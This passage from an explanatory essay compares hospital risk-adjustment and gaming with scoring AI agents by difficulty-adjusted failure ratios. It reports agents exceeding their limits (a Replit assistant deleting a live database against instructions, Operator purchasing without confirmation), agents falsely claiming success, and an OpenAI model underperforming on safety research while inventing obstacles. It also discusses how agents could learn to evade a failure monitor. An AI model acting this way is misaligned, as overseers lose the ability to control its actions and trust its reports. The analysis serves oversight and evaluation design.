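| All | 79.1% | 75.0% |

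Many hospitals still face penalties because one high ratio is enough to trigger one. If the four ratios were independent, 94% of hospitals would be above the median on at least one ratio.

The sums are small. Shashikumar, Waken and colleagues (2022), in *Three-Year Impact Of Stratification In The Medicare Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, found that the change lowered penalties by 0.09 percentage points of Medicare payments at hospitals with the most poor patients, which they call "a modest step toward equity". Total penalties must stay the same, according to CMS's own description of the program, *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, so other hospitals pay more. For the 2026 financial year, Becker's Hospital Review reports average penalties of 0.33% at hospitals with the most poor patients and 0.35% at those with the fewest.

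These nearly equal penalties don't show that the care is equally good. Each hospital competes only with its own group, so penalties would even out in the same way if every hospital with many poor patients gave bad care. McCarthy and colleagues cite evidence that hospitals do differ, from a study of patients admitted twice for similar illnesses, once to a hospital with a good readmission record and once to a hospital with a bad one. The same patients were readmitted more often after staying at the hospitals with worse records.

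But poor patients are also readmitted more often than others from the same hospital. *Factors Associated With Disparities in Hospital Readmission Rates Among US Adults* found this at 97% to 99% of hospitals, depending on the illness, though the typical gap was only 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Poor patients may be sicker than their records show, which could explain part of the gap. In *Association of Medicaid Eligibility With Surgical Readmission Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, the link between poverty and readmission after surgery was no longer significant when researchers used more detailed clinical data. If that holds more widely, better measures of illness would settle part of the dispute.

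### Users whom every agent serves badly

For agents, the counterpart of a poor patient might be a user who writes unclear requests or works in a second language. Suppose the average agent fails on 10% of requests from fluent writers and 20% of requests from everyone else. An agent with these same rates has an O/E ratio of 1.00 whatever its mix of users. That is fair for comparing agents, but the ratio doesn't show that requests from the second group fail twice as often.

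Handling different wording is also part of an agent's job, much as providing interpreters is part of a hospital's. Rabanser and colleagues reworded tasks without changing their meaning and found that some models' success rates fell much more than others'. Adjusting for wording would still show which agents handle it worse than average, but it would hide a weakness they all share. An operator should therefore publish the failure rate for each group of users beside the adjusted ratio, as the Forum's panel recommended.

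### Never events

Hospitals get no allowance for difficulty when they make certain mistakes. The National Quality Forum's *Serious Reportable Events*, usually called never events, are "serious, largely preventable, and harmful clinical events", such as operating on the wrong patient or leaving an instrument inside a patient. The Forum first endorsed the list in 2002. Hospitals count these events one by one, without calculating how many an average hospital would have had. The Leapfrog Group (2025), which rates American hospitals, lists nine things a hospital should do after each event, beginning with an apology and an explanation to the patient or family.

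The definitions still allow for difficulty. In Medical Algorithms' summary of the 2011 list, a death during or just after surgery counts only if the patient was in the healthiest class that anaesthetists use. The original definition of surgery on the wrong body part, reproduced in Relias Media's *NQF’s list of ‘serious reportable events’*, excludes emergencies that arise during an operation or make it impossible to get consent. The Forum decided in advance which circumstances excuse a hospital, so nobody has to estimate their effect afterwards.

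Medical Algorithms notes that some of these events may be outside a hospital's control. A related Medicare programme penalises hospitals for a wider range of safety events. *Association of Stratification by Proportion of Patients Dually Enrolled* reports that the programme's penalties fall disproportionately on hospitals that serve the poor, perhaps because their patients are sicker in ways the data don't record. As the list of events grows, a raw count will depend more on which patients a hospital treats.

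### Should agents have never events?

Rabanser and colleagues describe two incidents that would be obvious candidates for counting in full, however difficult the task. An AI assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Another candidate would be an agent deceiving a user about what it has done.

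The case for making no allowance for difficulty is that an agent can avoid breaking an explicit prohibition however hard the task is. If it can't free up disk space without deleting a customer's data, it can stop and report that. Difficulty excuses a failure to finish the task, but not breaking the prohibition. Adjustment could also make a shared fault look normal. If agents on average deleted data without permission once in every 1,000 hard tasks, an agent that did so at that rate would have an O/E ratio of 1.00, and its operator might see no reason to act.

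The opposing case is that hard tasks may tempt agents into shortcuts, in which case a raw count misrepresents how prone each agent is to take them. Suppose A and B both take a forbidden shortcut in 0.1% of easy tasks and 1% of hard ones:

A: 900 × 0.1% + 100 × 1% = 1.9 shortcuts per 1,000 tasks

B: 200 × 0.1% + 800 × 1% = 8.2 shortcuts per 1,000 tasks

B takes more than four times as many shortcuts as A, although the two agents would behave identically on the same work. Replacing B with A would not reduce the number of shortcuts, because A would also take 8.2 on B's work.

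How far this happens in practice is uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues found that Gemini models and many Claude models took more actions on the harder tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, but taking more actions does not necessarily mean having more incentive to break a rule.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different questions. An operator should investigate every unauthorised deletion, regardless of the agent or the difficulty of its task. To decide whether another agent would be safer, the operator needs the adjusted rate, or tests that put both agents in the same tempting situation. The operator may also find a better remedy than replacing the agent by looking at the rates by difficulty. In the example, 8.0 of B's 8.2 shortcuts come from hard tasks, so requiring a person's approval for risky actions on those tasks could prevent nearly all of B's shortcuts.

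A list of never events for agents should be short and its definitions narrow. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, agents misreported their own work in more than a fifth of the episodes where developers objected. Some of those agents were probably just mistaken about whether their code worked. If every false claim of success counted as deception, the operator would have too many cases to investigate, and difficulty would matter again, because agents are more likely to be wrong about hard tasks. The definition of deception could cover only claims that the agent's own log contradicts, such as saying it ran a test that it never ran.

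### Why severity needs its own number

An average success rate counts a misnamed folder and a permanently deleted document alike, and adjusting for difficulty doesn't change that. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how much harm results. A language model reviews each run and grades any violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0) in severity, and only the worst violation in a run counts. The safety score is

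safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

They also exclude this score from their overall measure of reliability. If the score made up a quarter of an average, an agent that did something disastrous in 1% of its tasks would lose only 0.0025 points out of 1.

The safety score is itself an average, though, and can hide the same problem. Suppose one agent has 40 low-severity violations in 1,000 tasks and another has 10 high-severity ones:

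first agent: 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99

second agent: 1 − 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.99

With these weights, one deleted database counts only as much as four misnamed folders, so an operator should report the raw number of high-severity incidents alongside any score.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on simulated customer service. The newest models broke rules much less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Each model did only 26 tasks, five times each, so a model with no severe violations in those 130 runs could still have a true severe violation rate of over 2%, which would be far too high for an agent that handles payments unsupervised.

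### What the law requires companies to report

Laws treat AI incidents much as hospitals treat never events. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report each serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

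The duty to report under Article 73 doesn't depend on how many tasks the system had done or how difficult they were. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those rules now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. This probably delays most reporting under Article 73 too. A separate article already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

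California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a much higher threshold for harm. Developers of the most advanced models must report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a catastrophic risk that materialises. A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An agent that deleted one company's database would be very unlikely to qualify. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life. According to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Like Article 73, the law does not require developers to report exposure or difficulty.

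These omissions make the totals useless for comparing companies whose agents do different amounts of work. They still make sense in a law meant to get a quick response to serious harm, since an authority can investigate a death without knowing how much the agents were used. In California, outsiders can't get the missing context from the individual reports, because the public has no right to see them (CalMatters, 2025). The state will publish a summary from 2027, and readers could turn its counts into rates if it included each developer's volume of use.

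## How can difficulty adjustment be gamed?

Vendors have a strong reason to argue about how hard their agents' tasks were when firms choose agents by their O/E ratios, whereas developers have little reason to do so when regulators only collect reports of serious harm. A vendor can lower its agent's ratio by improving the agent, but also by making the agent's tasks look harder, steering the agent away from tasks that are harder than they look, or keeping some failures out of the count. Hospitals and schools have had all of these problems.

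### Making tasks look harder

Upcoding means recording cases as more severe than they are. Suppose the reference rates stay fixed at 2.82% for easy tasks and 15.56% for hard ones, and A's vendor relabels some of A's 900 easy tasks as hard. Each relabelled task adds 0.127 to A's expected failures, although A's work and its 47 actual failures stay the same.

| Easy tasks relabelled as hard | Expected failures | O/E ratio |
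|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.9 | 1.15 |
| 48 | 47.0 | 1.00 |
| 66 | 49.3 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 53.7 | 0.88 |

Relabelling about 5% of A's easy tasks as hard makes A look average. Relabelling 66 tasks brings it level with B, and relabelling 100 puts it ahead, although A is worse than B at both easy and hard tasks. Comparing the agents on hard tasks alone doesn't reveal the relabelling, because only about 3 of the 100 relabelled tasks failed. Including them lowers A's failure rate on tasks labelled hard from 20% to 11.5%, below B's 15%.

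In England, the best-known dispute about upcoding concerned palliative care. The HSMR allows for patients who come into hospital to die, since no hospital could have saved them. Straight Statistics reports that hospitals used the palliative care code for fewer than 400 deaths a month in 2004 and 1,800 a month by 2009. The code's share of hospital deaths rose from 5% in 2007–08 to 11.3% in the spring of 2009, and in 2008–09 some hospitals used it for more than half of their deaths. At Walsall, where the ratio fell by more than 30% in three years, the medical director attributed a third of the recent improvement to palliative coding. Irwin Mitchell's *Hospitals covering up death stats* (2014), a law firm's summary of Dr Foster's figures, reports that the code's share of deaths at one Hertfordshire trust rose from 9.92% in 2008 to 43.18% in 2012.

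These figures don't prove that anyone cheated, because more people die in hospital where there are few hospices, and a hospital that had neglected the code was right to start using it. Brian Jarman, who developed the HSMR, replied that the code made a large difference to only a few trusts and didn't move them between categories. But he believed that a handful of hospitals had lowered their ratios significantly by using it heavily. Hospitals knew that coding mattered. When Basildon and Thurrock received the worst HSMR in England in 2009, it decided to recruit more coders rather than more doctors. Jarman says that inspectors later found poor care there.

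Some results were implausibly good. Hawkes (2010) pointed out in *Patient coding and the ratings game* that Mid Staffordshire's ratio for deaths after a broken hip was 19.87, against a national average of 100. The trust attributed its low ratio to better coding.

The newer SHMI does not adjust for palliative care. NHS Digital's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026) explains that trusts differ too much in how they code it. Ignoring the code removes the incentive to overuse it, but also penalises hospitals that really do care for more dying patients. NHS Digital therefore publishes each trust's rate of palliative care coding alongside its SHMI.

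In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's risk-adjusted death rate after coronary bypass surgery. Hospitals supplied the patient data that determined their expected deaths. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld reported in 1995 that the share of bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% in 1989 to 17.4% in 1991, and the share with heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%. Patients can't have become that much sicker in two years, though part of the rise may have come from hospitals recording illnesses they had previously missed.

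Upcoding is most effective for patients who are already at high risk. In the hospital example from earlier, one more recorded illness adds 0.5 to a patient's log-odds of death. That raises the lowest risk in the table from 1.8% to 2.9% and the highest from 31.0% to 42.6%, so upcoding the highest-risk patient adds ten times as many expected deaths. A simulation with records from all 16 Dutch heart-surgery centres showed the same pattern. To look average, an underperforming centre had to record four risk factors 1.8 times as often if it upcoded patients at random, but only 1.1 times as often if it upcoded its highest-risk patients.

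A vendor could also raise the expected rates without changing the labels. Suppose A's vendor adds an old, weak agent to the reference pool and gives it 1,000 easy tasks, of which it fails 80. The pool's failure rate on easy tasks rises to 111 / 2,100 = 5.29%, and its rate on hard tasks doesn't change. A's expected failures rise to 63.1 and its ratio falls to 0.74. B's ratio falls only to 0.92, because B does few easy tasks.

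### Choosing the tasks

New York's report cards gave surgeons a reason to choose healthier patients. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, explain why risk adjustment doesn't remove this reason. A surgeon who examines a patient can see things the risk model leaves out, and can turn away patients who are sicker than their records suggest. Weak surgeons gain most from choosing healthy patients if their results on easy cases are nearly as good as anyone's, which seems likely. And even if the model is right on average, a few unlucky deaths among very sick patients can damage a surgeon's reputation much more than a few lucky survivals improve it.

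Dranove and colleagues tested whether surgeons responded this way. They used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare trends in New York and Pennsylvania, which had introduced report cards, with trends in other states. They measured how ill patients were by their hospital costs and days in hospital during the previous year. On these measures, bypass patients in the two states became 3.7% to 5.3% healthier relative to patients elsewhere, but heart-attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away, did not.

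Heart-attack patients in the two states also became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have bypass surgery within a year, from a base of 13.1%. The whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Those who had been did worse after the report cards. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. One benefit was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

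California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* describes a more favourable study of New York's elderly patients up to 1992. The share who left the state for bypass surgery fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, and elderly heart-attack patients became more likely to have the operation. Deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33%, compared with 19% nationally. This is good evidence that surgeons weren't driving patients out of the state, but it doesn't contradict Dranove and colleagues, who also found more surgery overall. The death rate also covers only people who had surgery, so it can't show what happened to those whom surgeons turned down.

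David Cutler and colleagues followed New York's hospitals from 1991 to 1999. Hospitals with poor ratings lost relatively healthy patients to their competitors, and their risk-adjusted death rates later improved. This left them with sicker patients, the opposite of what one would expect if they had mainly been avoiding sick patients. The two studies also cover different periods, so the avoidance may have been strongest at the start. Dranove and colleagues had only two states in their treated group, so they can't rule out that something else changed there at the same time.

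Surgeons say that they avoid risky patients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 66% of New York's heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. The state published death rates for bypass surgery but not for the aortic operation. More recently, *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* found that patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood, received mechanical heart support less often in states with public reporting.

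Some states responded by excluding heart-attack patients who were in shock from the published figures. Leivaditis and colleagues report that doctors then became less reluctant to treat them. But the exclusion also creates an incentive to record patients as being in shock, because those patients no longer count.

Agents and their vendors can choose tasks too. An agent can refuse a task or escalate it to a person, and a vendor's software can send it to another agent. An agent can lower its adjusted incident rate by refusing tasks that are harder than their labels. Refusing tasks just because the log marks them as hard doesn't help, because expected failures fall along with observed ones. Suppose that among B's 800 hard tasks, 200 fail 30% of the time and 600 fail 10% of the time, and the two groups look the same in the log.

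B refuses 100 hard tasks at random: O/E = (124 − 15) / (130.1 − 15.6) = 0.95

B refuses 100 of the hardest: O/E = (124 − 30) / (130.1 − 15.6) = 0.82

Like the surgeon, an agent often has information that the difficulty rating lacks, because it can explore the code or files before deciding, while the rating may be based only on the user's request.

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) shows how much choosing which runs to count could lower an agent's failure rate. The researchers built an agent on the model Qwen3.7-plus and gave it 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. It fully solved 80.3% of them. When the researchers discarded the fifth of runs that looked riskiest from the agent's behaviour, the share solved among the rest rose to 88.2%. This cut the failure rate by 40% without improving the agent. The risk score used the whole run, so a vendor could get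 this result only by withdrawing tasks after they had been run. Failure was harder to predict before the agent's first action (an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.83 for complete runs).

Whether a firm scores agents individually or together also affects who gains from choosing tasks. Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, argues that hospital report cards encourage surgeons to share out patients sensibly, whereas report cards for individual surgeons encourage them to avoid risky ones. Similarly, a firm that scores all of a vendor's agents together gives the vendor no reason to move hard tasks between them, though the vendor still gains if all its agents refuse the same task. Publicity may matter as well. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a blog post that reviews a few studies, concludes that report cards affect patient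 selection only when the public can see them. They also seem to improve care only then, so keeping agents' ratios private could remove an incentive to improve.

### Keeping failures out of the count

The HSMR counts only deaths in hospital, so a hospital can lower its ratio by sending dying patients home or to another institution. The SHMI also counts deaths within 30 days of discharge. Hawkes reported in *Government uses new method to judge performance of hospitals* that it was introduced to try to prevent gaming. A firm can likewise follow each agent's task for a fixed period after it ends. For example, if an engineer has to undo an agent's repair within 30 days, the task counts as a failure even though it passed at the time. The firm then has to wait an extra month for every ratio.

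Some teachers have changed their pupils' test answers. In 2003, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt published a method for detecting such cheating in Chicago's test results. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose pupils shared unlikely runs of identical answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year. When teachers are judged by value-added, such cheating also harms other teachers, because the inflated score becomes the next year's baseline and the next teacher seems to have made the pupils worse.

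Vendors have a more respectable way to remove failures, which is to blame them on something else. Suppose A's vendor persuades the firm to excuse seven of A's 47 failures as outages, four on easy tasks and three on hard ones:

O/E = (47 − 7) / (40.9 − 0.6) = 0.99

Excusing seven failures helps A about as much as relabelling 48 easy tasks, so operators should spend more effort checking excuses than labels. Those seven are 15% of A's failures, whereas real faults in the environment caused only 1% of failures in CHI-Bench, the healthcare benchmark.

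Splitting up work can also lower an agent's ratio of actual to expected failures. Suppose B's vendor logs each of 100 hard jobs as ten easy tasks, and a job that goes wrong still produces one failure. B then has 15 failures in 1,000 tasks instead of 15 in 100. Its expected failures on this work rise from 15.6 to 28.2, and its overall ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.87. At these reference rates, splitting a hard job lowers the ratio if it is split into six or more easy tasks. Counting each job the user asked for as one task, however many steps the agent divides it into, prevents this. That is easy for a bug report but difficult when a user works with one agent all day and keeps changing the request.

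### Distortions that come from the model

Agents can also distort their own records when neither the vendor nor the operator wants them to. When Kumar and colleagues' agent failed, it usually reported success. The researchers also ran a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on the same tasks:

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 361 tasks | 71 (19.7%) | 248 (68.7%) |
| Failures that ended in a claim of success | 64 | 118 |
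| Other failures | 7 (1.9%) | 130 (36.0%) |
| Times the agent declared failure | 0 | 142 |

A firm that believed every claim of success would see only the failures in the third row. The weaker agent failed 3.5 times as often as the stronger one, but would seem to have failed almost 19 times as often. Difficulty adjustment can't correct this, because both agents did the same tasks.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability removed the agent's willingness to report trouble, but their counts suggest a less striking explanation. The weaker agent claimed success in 214 runs, and the number of remaining runs, 147, matches the number that reached the 100-step limit. Nearly all of its 142 declarations of failure therefore probably came when it ran out of steps, and they may reflect how its software handles the limit. The finding about the stronger agent doesn't depend on this comparison.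 That agent never used its tool for declaring failure in about 9,100 calls to the model, even in runs where its reasoning included remarks such as "Wait, I've been going in circles."

The researchers found no sign of strategic deception by the agent. But OpenAI has reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which are unrelated to improving a score.

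An agent could still lower its O/E ratio by inventing obstacles if the difficulty rating relied on the agent's own account. Suppose a rater reads A's explanation each time it fails an easy task, believes it, and relabels the task as hard. All 27 of those failures move into the hard group, which raises A's expected failures to 44.4 and lowers its ratio from 1.15 to 1.06. A would also have no failures on its remaining 873 easy tasks. The rater could do this in good faith, since a task looks harder after an agent has failed it.

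The reference pool can also hide underperformance. Suppose a model could complete 90% of a certain kind of task but holds back and completes only 80%. If most agents in the pool use that model, the expected failure rate for the task becomes 20% and those agents' ratios are 1.00, so the analyst would conclude that the work is hard. OpenAI found its model's drop in performance by framing matched tasks as either safety research or capabilities work and comparing the results. An operator can use the same method, but only if it already suspects which feature of a task makes the model hold back.

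Contracts, audits and penalties can deter a vendor from relabelling tasks, but a model's behaviour has to be changed in training, and training on the wrong measure can make it worse. If a vendor rewards its agents for low adjusted incident rates and logs their claims of success without checking them, training will favour agents that claim success, whether or not anyone intended it. Kumar and colleagues warn of a similar problem with their own monitor, which detects failures from signs such as repetition and changes of approach. An agent could learn to avoid those signs, and they recommend never training an agent against its monitor. At one setting, the monitor caught 42% of failures and raised false alarms on about 7% of successful runs. It caught none of the failures on document tasks, which tended to end quickly and quietly.

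### What the defences cost

The most direct defence against upcoding is to have someone other than the vendor rate each task before it is assigned. This rules out ratings based on the agent's own account and ratings made after a failure. At five minutes a task, a person would need 83 hours to rate 1,000 tasks. A language model would cost much less, but either rater needs access to work that may be confidential. Independent ratings can also be inaccurate. On SWE-bench Verified, a predictor given a task's description and code got only about a third of the information about difficulty that agents' results revealed. An agent that explores tasks before accepting them can exploit what the ratings miss by choosing tasks that are easier than rated.

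Audits can check ratings that already exist. If A's vendor relabelled 100 easy tasks, half of the 200 tasks that A's log marks as hard would be wrong, and an auditor who examined 20 of them would find about ten. But an audit can't establish whether the mislabelling was deliberate. An honest labeller who gets 5% of labels wrong would mark 45 of A's easy tasks as hard, nearly as many as the 48 that make A look average. The auditor should therefore correct the counts either way. Auditors may also be unable to trace some errors to a cause. According to The Independent's *NHS warning over hospitals 'fiddling figures' to meet targets*, the National Audit Office reviewed waiting-time records at seven English trusts, and around half were wrong or had no evidence to support them.

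An easier check is to plot the share of each agent's tasks labelled as hard. In the Dutch heart-surgery data, charts of individual risk factors detected every simulated case in which a centre upcoded random patients, but only 44% of those in which it upcoded high-risk patients. A chart of patients' average predicted risk detected them all. If A's share of hard tasks jumped from 10% to 20%, the change would be far too large to be chance, but the firm would still have to find out whether the work had changed. The chart would also miss a vendor that upcodes from the first day, because its share would not jump.

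Freezing the reference pool stops vendors from adding weak agents to it, provided that the firm chose the pool fairly. It also protects other agents from one vendor's upcoding. If the firm recalculated the rates after A's vendor relabelled 100 tasks, B's ratio would rise from 0.95 to 1.03, although nothing about B had changed. But A gains more from upcoding when the rates are frozen, because its ratio falls to 0.88 instead of 0.92. Frozen rates also go out of date. As agents improve, nearly all of them will have ratios below 1, and new kinds of task will have no expected rate.

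Refused tasks need a rule of their own. These are B's ratios under three possible rules, after it refuses 100 of its hardest tasks:

| Rule for refused tasks | O/E ratio |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.82 |
| Count each one as a failure | 1.49 |
| Give them to a backup agent and charge its failures to B | 0.95 |

Counting every refusal as a failure is too harsh, because some tasks are impossible. OSWorld includes 27 impossible tasks. Using an initial check, Kumar and colleagues' agent correctly refused 20 of them and didn't refuse any possible task. It attempted the other seven and falsely claimed success. A firm that punished all refusals would encourage more false claims like these. The backup rule removes B's gain from refusing if the backup agent fails about as often as B would have. It requires a second attempt at every refused task, though testing a random sample would give a rough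 answer. Tasks that the backup agent also can't do should go to a person, who can decide whether refusing was right.

Random assignment lets A and B be compared without the labels, but it sends some hard tasks to the worse agent. If each were randomly assigned 1,600 tasks, they would together have about 296 failures, around 22 more than the 274 or so expected in the same number of tasks under their usual assignments. Agents could also still refuse tasks after receiving them, and vendors could still excuse failures and split up jobs.

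If an agent reports a failure as a success, no method of assigning or rating tasks will detect it. Someone has to check a random sample of finished work. Of the stronger agent's 331 claims of success on OSWorld, 64 were false, so a reviewer who checked 50 of them at random would expect to find about ten false claims. If only 1% of an agent's claims were false, the reviewer would have a 60% chance of finding none in 50 checks.
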